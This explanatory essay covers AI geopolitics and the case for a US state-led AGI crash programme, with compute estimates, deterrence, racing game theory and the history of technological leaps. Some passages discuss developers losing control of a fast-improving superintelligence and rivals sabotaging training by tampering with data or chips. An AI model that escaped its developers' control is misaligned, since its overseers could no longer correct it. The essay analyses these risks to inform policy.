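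Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He added that this had nothing to do with the competition, in which America had to stay ahead. The Straits Times and other outlets attribute the agreement to this interview, not to a published text. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. It could require an officer to approve every strike, or only require somebody to approve the start of a campaign.

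## Could one crash programme decide the outcome?

Talks like those in Washington and Shenzhen would matter much less if one project could settle the contest for good. Some people expect this and conclude that the United States needs a single state-led project to do it first.

### The argument, step by step

The argument has five steps.

1. AI becomes able to do AI research and so speeds up its own development. This is an empirical claim, and researchers can already measure how much AI speeds up their work.
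2. The developer that gets there first pulls further ahead. This is also empirical. The history of past leads is relevant but not conclusive, because AI did little of the research behind them.
3. The lead grows into a decisive strategic advantage. This is empirical in principle, but nobody can test it before such a system exists.
4. A single state project would get there sooner than competing companies. This is empirical, and it is the easiest step to put numbers on.
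5. The government will therefore run the project, or ought to. "Will" is a forecast that events can confirm or refute. "Ought to" also depends on how people weigh national security against other dangers.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) illustrates the first step with an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. A developer that ran 10,000 copies would have the equivalent of a million researchers. Even if this labour made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

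This could widen a lead. Suppose two laboratories are six months apart and each speeds up tenfold once it has such an AI. In the six months before the follower gets one, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old rate. The follower is still six months behind in time, but the gap between their systems has grown tenfold. Theft, copying or diminishing returns would narrow that gap.

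The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Expecting AI to provide one is a much stronger claim than expecting AI to help armies. Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two levels of military advantage. A cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's power and water systems would give its owner great leverage over that country, but the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would remove even that threat, perhaps because AI had located every submarine and mobile missile launcher or made a working missile shield, and only this second level would clearly be decisive. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence designed them.

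In "The Project", part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He compares the change to spring 2020, when the country went within weeks from largely ignoring Covid to shutting down, and Congress approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP.

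Aschenbrenner favours a state project mainly because he thinks that companies cannot stop Chinese spies from stealing a finished model, and that no chief executive should command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world. He also expects a government chain of command to handle emergencies more seriously than start-ups competing for customers. These reasons would still count if a state project were no faster than the companies, but they depend heavily on the first three steps.

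### When can money buy AGI?

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) proposes a way to tell whether a government could get AGI sooner by spending more money. It starts from a problem's "surface area", which is how far people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. Making bomb fuel had a large surface area by 1942, so General Groves could put separate teams on several methods at once. Ten years earlier it had hardly any. Levin and Maas think the United States would probably still have had no bomb by 1935 even if it had spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932, because nobody knew what to spend the money on.

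As theory improves, more people can work on the problem at once, until most of the remaining work is engineering. Levin and Maas call this stage the runway. They argue that a project with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing ones could then reach AGI within several years, when the field might otherwise need more than a decade. They estimate the cost at roughly $80 billion a year, based on the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project and Apollo took at their peaks.

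Levin and Maas considered three scenarios. In the one they thought most likely, AI was approaching the runway but still needed some basic discoveries. In the second, AI was already on the runway, and developers could get to AGI just by making models like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, much larger. In the third, no runway would ever appear, because AGI would come from one last unpredictable idea that cost almost nothing to apply. A crash programme makes sense only if the field is on the runway. If it starts too early, it may fail like Strategic Computing, which they give as an example of a misjudged runway. If AGI is waiting for one idea, nobody knows what to fund.

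"Roadmap to a Roadmap" suggests judging where the field stands by asking whether researchers have a list of sub-problems that would add up to AGI, and whether they can predict how performance rises with data and compute. Extra resources would also help more if progress depends more on equipment than on new ideas, if there are several ways around each obstacle, and if experiments give quick results. Outsiders can also watch how people with inside knowledge behave. If leading scientists could not say how they would use a much bigger budget, the stage at which a crash programme could greatly speed up progress is probably some way off.

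In 2020 the behaviour of insiders suggested that AI had not reached the runway. No AI laboratory had a multibillion-dollar annual budget, although Amazon, Alphabet, Intel, Microsoft and Apple each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development. Microsoft had promised OpenAI $1 billion over several years, and GPT-3 had cost an estimated $12 million to train. Levin and Maas reasoned that if anyone could have made a convincing case that AGI was within reach, a rich company would have been investing far more. They had also heard no credible rumours of a secret state project.

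### What the spending of 2026 shows

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the laboratories' backers Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. That is about nine times the budget that Levin and Maas thought only a few of the richest governments could afford. In the third quarter, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

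Spending plans for 2027 are even larger. Bank of America expects the biggest data-centre companies to invest up to $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, plans to spend $278 billion on its data centres that year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report.

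Levin and Maas's test is less informative when companies spend than when they don't. Rich companies that decline to invest probably see no way to buy AGI, but those that invest heavily may just expect to sell more of their existing products. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft's customers still want more computing than the company can supply, so its new data centres could pay off even if AGI never arrived. Some of the money also goes on other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. And because the companies watch one another closely, their four large budgets don't reflect independent judgements about AGI.

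Investors seem less sure than the companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost about $500 billion in market value in one day in October 2026, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Levin and Maas warned that any company, investor or government could misjudge the runway. Spending on this scale is good evidence that well-informed people believe more compute will produce more valuable AI. It doesn't prove them right, and it is even weaker evidence about whether AGI is a few years of engineering away.

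The other signs are mixed. Progress has become very capital-intensive, and scaling laws provide part of the forecast that Levin and Maas wanted. Researchers also have several ways to improve a model besides making it larger, but they still lack an agreed list of sub-problems.

Heavy spending by companies could start a race between states even if the companies are wrong about what it will achieve. Levin and Maas expect that a government that thinks a crash programme could now succeed will assume its rival can launch one too, and will start immediately despite its doubts.

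### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

Even if more compute leads to AGI, a state project speeds up progress only if it gets more compute or gets it sooner. Writing for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, Berg and Ho (2025) tried to estimate the gain in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* In their scenario, the US government pools most of the country's private AI chips and invests $244 billion a year. That is 0.8% of GDP, which they give as NASA's share at the height of Apollo. Apollo itself took half that share.

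Berg and Ho calculated the largest possible training run in two ways. One starts from the budget:

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, and 80% of it goes on hardware.
2. A dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chip buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second. Newer chips give 30% more per dollar each year, so three years of spending buy as much as 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 years at the starting price.
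3. Multiplying 0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ gives about 1.7 × 10²² operations per second.
4. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations.
5. In practice the chips do useful work at about 40% of their rated speed, but they run twice as fast if the developer stores numbers less precisely. Multiplying by 0.4 and then by 2 leaves 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The other calculation follows the trend in Nvidia's sales, from which Berg and Ho expected spending on AI hardware in the United States to average about $230 billion a year anyway. The imagined project would therefore mostly redirect money that companies were already going to spend. The country would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, which they say could perform around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. That looks a little high, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion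 of the less precise operations per second. At 40% of that rate, 27 million H100s would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days.

Berg and Ho's headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP lies between their two results. A training run of that size would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and 500 times as much as Grok 3, whose training run was the largest they knew of. They think the project could complete it by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of schedule.

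Pooling the chips would produce about half of this gain. According to Berg and Ho, pooling would multiply the largest developer's compute by four or five. Compute for the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so this increase equals roughly one year of growth.

Berg and Ho estimate that the project would also need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. A server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip, so 27 million chips would draw 34 gigawatts, or 38 with another 10% for cooling and other overheads. Berg and Ho count only 40% of this to reflect how heavily the chips are used, then roughly halve it because newer chips are more efficient. Companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired power capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project's orders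 priority.

The power estimate is probably too low, because a chip working at 40% of its rated speed usually draws well over 40% of its maximum power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that these chips need over 10 gigawatts. At that ratio, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 18 gigawatts, though chips sold in 2026 and 2027 should be more efficient.

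Berg and Ho acknowledge several other limits. Developers can't safely jump to a training run 500 times larger than any before it. They first do smaller runs to find faults, and more money can't easily speed these up. That may be one reason OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. A war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the most advanced chips, might prompt the government to start such a project, but it might also leave Nvidia unable to deliver the chips. Even in peacetime, a buyer this large could push up prices. The estimate also covers only compute, not whether the resulting model would be AGI.

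### How the estimate looks at the end of 2026

| | Berg and Ho's national project | More recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Annual spending | $244 billion | $720–740 billion in 2026 (four companies, all capital investment) |
| Chips, in H100-equivalents | 27 million | More than 15 million worldwide in January 2026; 1.7 million at OpenAI at the end of 2025 |
| Power | 7.4 gigawatts | Over 10 gigawatts worldwide; 1.9 gigawatts at OpenAI |

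The four companies are already investing about three times the imagined budget of $244 billion a year, so the total would rise by a third if the government added that amount. According to Epoch AI, new AI computing capacity was 2.7 times as large in 2025 as in 2024. At that pace, the industry grows by a third in less than four months without government money.

The stock of AI chips is growing faster than Berg and Ho expected. Epoch AI found that it tripled worldwide in 2025, and that by the end of the year Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it, or about 11 million H100-equivalents. If their stock also tripled in 2026, the five American companies would have more than 27 million one year sooner than Berg and Ho expected, although some of their data centres are outside the United States.

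Pooling might still make a difference. At the end of 2025, the five companies' chips had about six times the computing power of OpenAI's fleet, by Epoch AI's estimate of that fleet. But OpenAI was quadrupling its compute each year while the world's total tripled, so the benefit of pooling was shrinking. If OpenAI quadrupled its compute twice more, it would have about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, as many as the whole national project. It may well fall short, because each quadrupling is harder to pay for. Even if it succeeded, it would need many of the chips to serve customers, so it could not put them all into one training run.

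A national project would face the same problem with customers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and that Google's own AI laboratory can't use much of the company's compute because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for other services. To pool it all, the government would have to take compute away from businesses and from the billion or so people who use OpenAI's products. It would then have to replace the revenue that helps pay for new chips. A project that took only some of the chips would be easier to arrange but would gain less time.

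### Would rivals sabotage it?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals would not let a national project finish. Schmidt and Wang had both spent years warning that China was catching up in AI, so neither is naturally inclined to oppose competing with China.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a hypothetical US government compound in the desert, filled with chips and top researchers, whose declared aim is to monopolise superintelligence. China could watch it by satellite and would want to stop it, because the Americans might succeed or might lose control of what they had built. It could begin by spying, and then pay or blackmail insiders to tamper with the training data. Its hackers could make chips fail a little more often, which the Americans might not notice because training runs are unpredictable anyway. If that didn't work, China could attack the site's cooling or power supply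 and, as a last resort, bomb it. An underground site would take three to five times as long to build and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to spies and hackers.

This is the threat behind "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Hendrycks and his co-authors think this standoff already exists and could delay superintelligence long enough for the two countries to agree on inspections.

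The threat might not work. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, particularly while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. They are also unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough. But they think a government might risk war if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

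Aschenbrenner would treat sabotage as a reason for a state project, because he thinks only the government can protect data centres from a hostile state. Private data centres are also as easy to bomb as public ones. Merging them would still increase the danger, because an enemy would have one target instead of several, as Katzke and Futerman point out, and the United States would be announcing an aim that China might find intolerable.

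### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the assumptions behind a race. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a rival has good reason to attack before it is built. A rival that didn't understand the stakes would leave the project alone, but then America would have nobody to race. A rival that didn't know about the project wouldn't attack either, but data centres of the size needed are very hard to hide. A rival might also hold back if it expected to win, but a race that close would leave no time for safety.

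If the same assumptions hold, an accident is also more likely. A decisive advantage would require very fast improvement, and developers are most likely to lose control when systems improve that fast, because methods that control one system may fail on a much stronger one that arrives soon afterwards.

A project meant to protect American democracy might also end it, because the few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies could probably use it against their own country. Aschenbrenner has a similar fear but worries more about company chiefs. He argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for two centuries, and that no private laboratory has anything comparable. He wants Congress to be involved and the Senate to confirm the project's key officials, whereas even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan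 Project. Katzke and Futerman answer that a project built quickly and in secret would escape much of this oversight.

They still expect some governments to be tempted. In one of their examples, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If the leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build one, even though that endangers everyone. If they put the chance of China building one at 5% instead, they would hold back, so misjudging a rival could cause the disaster that the race was supposed to prevent.

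The 10% risk is also far above what some earlier scientists thought acceptable. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that Arthur Compton, who had urged speed on the American bomb project in 1942, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

Katzke and Futerman also use numbers to show how much trust mutual restraint requires. A country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their printed table seems to swap the values for racing alone and holding back alone, but the argument needs this order.) If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%.

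On these numbers, inspectors wouldn't have to catch every violation. But the result depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, each country would have to be more than 50% sure that the other wouldn't race.

Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary AI because such a project would need the largest data centres. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, when companies build huge data centres to serve their customers. Inspectors might have to check what the chips were doing as well as where they were, and governments would find such inspections harder to accept.

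Rendall and colleagues warn of three dangers in a race: the United States could lose it, start a war, or lose control of the AI. They discuss Aschenbrenner's reply that a country well ahead could give up part of its lead to work on safety. This assumes that China would not attack first, and that the United States could then persuade or force China to accept its safety rules. It also assumes that American leaders would choose to slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt this, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would pursue the goals its developers intended. They recommend sharing safety research even with rivals, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

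These objections are strongest against people who are sure that superintelligence would be decisive. Someone who thinks a decisive advantage is unlikely has less reason to fear a Chinese attack but also less reason to want a crash programme. The choice is hardest for a government that sees perhaps a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence would be decisive and cannot tell what its rival believes. Neither side of the argument settles what that government should do, though learning more about the rival would help.

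### Will governments take over AI?

Aschenbrenner calls a government project inevitable, whether or not it turns out well. But governments have left many vital technologies to private companies. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, and mostly buy them from companies that also sell to civilians. The armies keep later stages of production secret, such as how to turn engines and electronics into a stealth bomber. AI could follow this pattern if a general-purpose model is a raw material that the armed forces combine with their own data and tools. Governments would have more reason to take over if the model itself were the weapon, because a thief could then get most of the military capability by copying one file.

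The forecast is also hard to refute, because Situational Awareness allows for many kinds of project, including one in which AI companies work for the Pentagon much as Boeing does. Aschenbrenner's more specific predictions are easier to check. As of early December 2026, the leading American laboratories have not merged, their researchers have not moved to a secure government site, and the Genesis Mission does not aim at AGI. However, he gave the government until 2028 and expected it to act late. The government was slow with the atomic bomb too. After Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt in 1939 that such a bomb might be possible, Fermi waited months to receive $6,000 for research.

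If the government waits for a frightening demonstration of what AI can do, other countries may already have similar models by then and enough chips to run them. The government could act sooner without taking over anything, for example by helping laboratories protect their models from spies in return for a say in how the models are used.

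## Has AI advanced by large jumps or small steps?

A crash programme is easier to justify if AI advances in sudden leaps, because whoever makes the leap could get years ahead before rivals respond. The atomic bomb was such a leap. Language models have improved more gradually, through a few very good ideas, many small ones and an enormous increase in compute, although progress sped up noticeably when developers began training models to reason.

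### Leaps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) searched the history of technology for sudden leaps and measured each one by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five, so it came 95 years early. The investigation counts a leap of more than 100 years as large, and calls it robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly broke it.

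By 2020 the group had examined 37 trends (38 according to its main page). *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that caused large, robust leaps.

| Event | What leapt | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | About 2,100 |
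| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | About 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | About 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
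| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Temperature at which a material loses all electrical resistance | 140 |

The atomic bomb was the largest of these leaps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice. The first atomic bombs had about 4,500 times its power. Grace lists several features that might explain the leap. Fission was a new source of energy, and the Manhattan Project probably spent far more than anyone had spent on explosives before. Also, by the time scientists realised that a bomb was possible, it was already worth an enormous effort, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. AI Impacts found no clear sign that the bomb made explosive power cheaper, so whether a technology leapt can depend on the measure used.

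The first transatlantic telegraph cable is another example. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so it was far faster than a ship for short messages but slower for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

Some leaps happen because steady progress crosses a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liner a few years later. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, but none could cross the Atlantic nonstop until 1919. The first to do so flew about four times as fast as the best liner, so 16 years of ordinary improvement appeared in the transatlantic speed record all at once. Grace thinks people could have predicted the missile leap of 1957 in the same way. A missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one with enough range was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin.

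About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust leap. AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common leaps are in similar technologies, because it was looking for leaps when it picked the trends. It started from famous inventions and other people's suggestions, then chose measures for which it could find data. Even in these trends, large, robust leaps accounted for only 14% of all progress on average.

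Two of the trends concern AI, and neither had a leap of even ten years. One is the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other is scores in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, a victory that helped start the current AI boom. The lack of a leap in the contest scores is weak evidence, because there were only two years of earlier scores to compare with AlexNet's.

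### Measuring better methods

Language models can improve through better methods or more compute, and researchers looking for large jumps have to separate the two. They do this with the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method reduces the compute needed for the same result. If a model needs 300 units of compute to reach a certain score with an old method and 100 with a new one, the gain is threefold.

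A 2024 analysis of hundreds of language models estimated that the compute needed for a given result fell 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, halving about every eight months. The estimate is very uncertain. One critic thinks it may be about ten times too high, because the developers with the most compute also tended to have the best methods. Anson Ho, who led the analysis, now guesses in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with a likely range of twofold to 50-fold.

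A 22,000-fold gain could come from a few large discoveries or from hundreds of small ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that leading companies regularly find improvements, most of them about 1.2-fold, some twofold and a very few tenfold. Six 1.2-fold improvements would triple a developer's efficiency if their effects multiplied.

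The gains from separate improvements may not multiply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. For most components, it needed less than twice as much. Multiplied together, the separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older type of network, came to 21.7-fold, but the actual total was 7.9-fold. Even after including other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better training text, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at this small scale, which is short of 22,000-fold by a factor of about 290.

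### Two ideas that became more valuable with scale

The gap probably exists because some methods bring larger gains to developers with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues found two such methods: Google's 2017 Transformer design and a better way of dividing a compute budget.

Before the Transformer, many of the best language models used a design called long short-term memory, or LSTM. An LSTM processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of the text so far. Details from much earlier tend to fade from the summary, and the network must finish each word before starting the next. A Transformer compares each word directly with the words before it, through a mechanism called attention. During training it can do this for a whole passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

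Transformers and LSTMs both make fewer errors as compute grows, but Transformers improve faster. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well each design predicted the next piece of text, and subtracted the part of the error that no model can avoid. The remaining error fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.093 for Transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. Halving this error takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a Transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM, so each halving multiplies the Transformer's compute advantage by about 18. The researchers estimate that this advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, and 352-fold at 2023 levels for an early version of the Transformer.

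The other large gain came from correcting a mistake about how to spend extra compute. A developer can use it to make a model larger or to train it on more text. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan advised spending most of it on size. By their formula, a developer with 1,000 times as much compute should make the model about 155 times larger but train it on only 6.5 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that size and text should grow about equally, by roughly 32 times each in this example, and they trained a model called Chinchilla to test this conclusion.

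Kaplan's team based its recipe on small models, for which the newer recipe works about equally well. With larger compute budgets, the older recipe produces huge models trained on too little data, and the waste grows with the budget. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction made training 3.7 times as compute-efficient at 2023 compute levels, if developers had really been following the older recipe.

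The other improvements they counted contribute a further 2.6-fold gain. Multiplying 352 by 3.7 and 2.6 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023. Because gains multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold gain counts as half of a hundredfold one. On that scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction make up 88% of the total. The 2024 estimate is 6.5 times larger than this total, and the difference might come from better data or from many small improvements that nobody has measured.

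If this account is right, much of what looked like a steady flow of discoveries came from developers spending more on the same two ideas. Gundlach and colleagues show how the choice of baseline can mislead. They imagine a series of models with the same modern design, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers.

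### How far the small experiments can be trusted

The 3,360-fold total depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the weights that training adjusts), while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. The LSTM experiments stop at about 10¹⁷ operations, and the estimate for 2023 applies to 1.3 × 10²², roughly 100,000 times as many. When the researchers made the difference between the two designs' rates of improvement 25% larger or smaller, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Another version of this check gave a range from 17-fold to more than two million. The two big ideas supplied most of the gain in every version, so that finding is more reliable than the total.

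Gundlach and colleagues also point out that hardly anyone has studied how best to train large LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years tuning Transformers, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than their curve predicts.

Better training text may account for more of the progress. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes experiments covering 2019 to 2025, after the Transformer had become the standard design. For each year, the researchers chose one public recipe for building a model and one public collection of text, then trained small models on different combinations. Better text gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over the six years, much less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two separate gains.

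The training text improved in several steps. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of. By 2025 researchers were using a program to predict which pages from across the internet would help a model learn. None of these steps looks like a large jump, and their effect on the largest models is unclear. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites research in which filtering helps less as compute grows, and eventually doesn't help at all. It also cites evidence that the mixture-of-experts design becomes more valuable with scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted that design as a fixed twofold improvement, so they may have underestimated how much progress depends on compute.

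Many small improvements also make larger training runs possible, a benefit that a compute-equivalent gain doesn't measure. In a very large run, the adjustments to the weights can grow out of control or the chips can run out of memory. The Dwarkesh Podcast article argues that much model research contributed mainly by preventing such failures. If so, hundreds of modest engineering advances are part of the reason developers could spend so much more on compute.

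### How much of the frontier came from compute?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied finished models instead of running experiments. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each score came from training compute, methods available across the industry at the time, the developer's own methods, and factors specific to that model.

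Compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Shared methods also improved, so reaching a given score in early 2023 took 7.5 times as much compute as in late 2024. The compute used for the top-scoring model in the data grew far more, by about 5,000-fold.

Developers' own methods mattered more for small models, where the most efficient companies needed up to 61 times less compute than the least efficient. Models from the same company also varied widely. After allowing for the developer and the release date, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of that spread may come from companies adapting models to tasks that the test doesn't cover. Still, it suggests that a company with good methods can't count on every model turning out well.

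The 5,000-fold figure is less reliable than the general finding. It comes from comparing Meta's Llama 2 70B with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model, four months before Llama 2. Starting from GPT-4 would reduce both the growth in compute and the improvement in scores, so it is hard to know how the shares would change.

OpenAI also hasn't published how much compute it used for GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues rely on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. When Berg and Ho estimated the size of a national AI project in 2025, they knew of no training run larger than about 4 × 10²⁶. With that lower number, compute would have grown about 500-fold from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, which would account for roughly 85% of the improvement by Mertens and colleagues' equation. Compute also remained the main cause of frontier progress when Mertens and colleagues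 left out the models whose compute figures came from the same source as the GPT-4.5 estimate.

A more serious limit is that the data end in March 2025 and leave out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1. The researchers excluded these models because they couldn't measure the compute they use while answering. When the models were put back in, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. The link between compute and progress has since weakened further. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and put more effort into post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, yet GPT-5 was clearly better.

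### What reasoning training changed

A reasoning model works through problems in writing, and developers train it partly by rewarding correct answers that a computer can check. It learns to break problems into steps, and it can often improve its answers by working longer.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, estimated that the older GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much pre-training compute to match OpenAI's reasoning models on maths and science tests, although individual estimates ranged from no gain to 100-fold. A comparison of versions of Anthropic's Claude suggested that roughly half the gain came from the reasoning training and half from letting the model work for longer on each answer. The training probably added less than 20% to the compute used to train the model, but on these tests it may have been a bigger improvement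 than the Transformer.

Reasoning models did much better at competition mathematics but hardly better at creative writing or at guessing where someone had taken a photograph. This may be because developers can mark millions of maths answers automatically but have no equally easy way to mark a story.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI progress had sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of ability and checked which best predicted later results. On three measures, the best fit was one line for non-reasoning models and another for reasoning models. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three measures consist mostly of mathematics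 and programming, so progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

One of those three measures comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the original results, in which this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The growth was extremely fast but fairly smooth, and no single model accounted for most of it.

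By AI Impacts' standard, the jump to reasoning models was small. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which non-reasoning models have gained about six points a year. The full version of OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 143. The best non-reasoning model at the time scored 135, so o1 was about 15 months ahead at the non-reasoning models' rate of progress. A ten-year leap would have required a gain of 60 points at once, more than the roughly 40 points gained between GPT-4 in March 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

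The faster rate has mattered more than the initial jump. Since September 2024 the top score has risen by 14 points a year, which is 16 points more every two years than under the old trend. AI Impacts' standard is also demanding for a field that moves this quickly. Fifteen months of progress is a lot in AI, and whether it gives anyone a useful advantage depends on how soon rivals copy it.

More compute doesn't seem to explain most of this speed-up. Ho noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely reason. Better data would include the practice problems that developers use in reasoning training. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on data, and a government couldn't achieve the same progress just by building a larger data centre.

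### Ideas, spending and visible ability

A sudden advance in AI could be a jump in ideas, in spending or in what people see the technology do. Any of these can happen without the others.

The Transformer was a jump in ideas, but much of its value came later, as developers trained larger models. Training models to reason brought gains sooner. Spending has grown quickly but steadily. A crash programme would be a deliberate jump in spending. The one that Berg and Ho imagined would have brought the largest training runs forward by about two years. It would have achieved the most if there were already good ideas to spend the money on.

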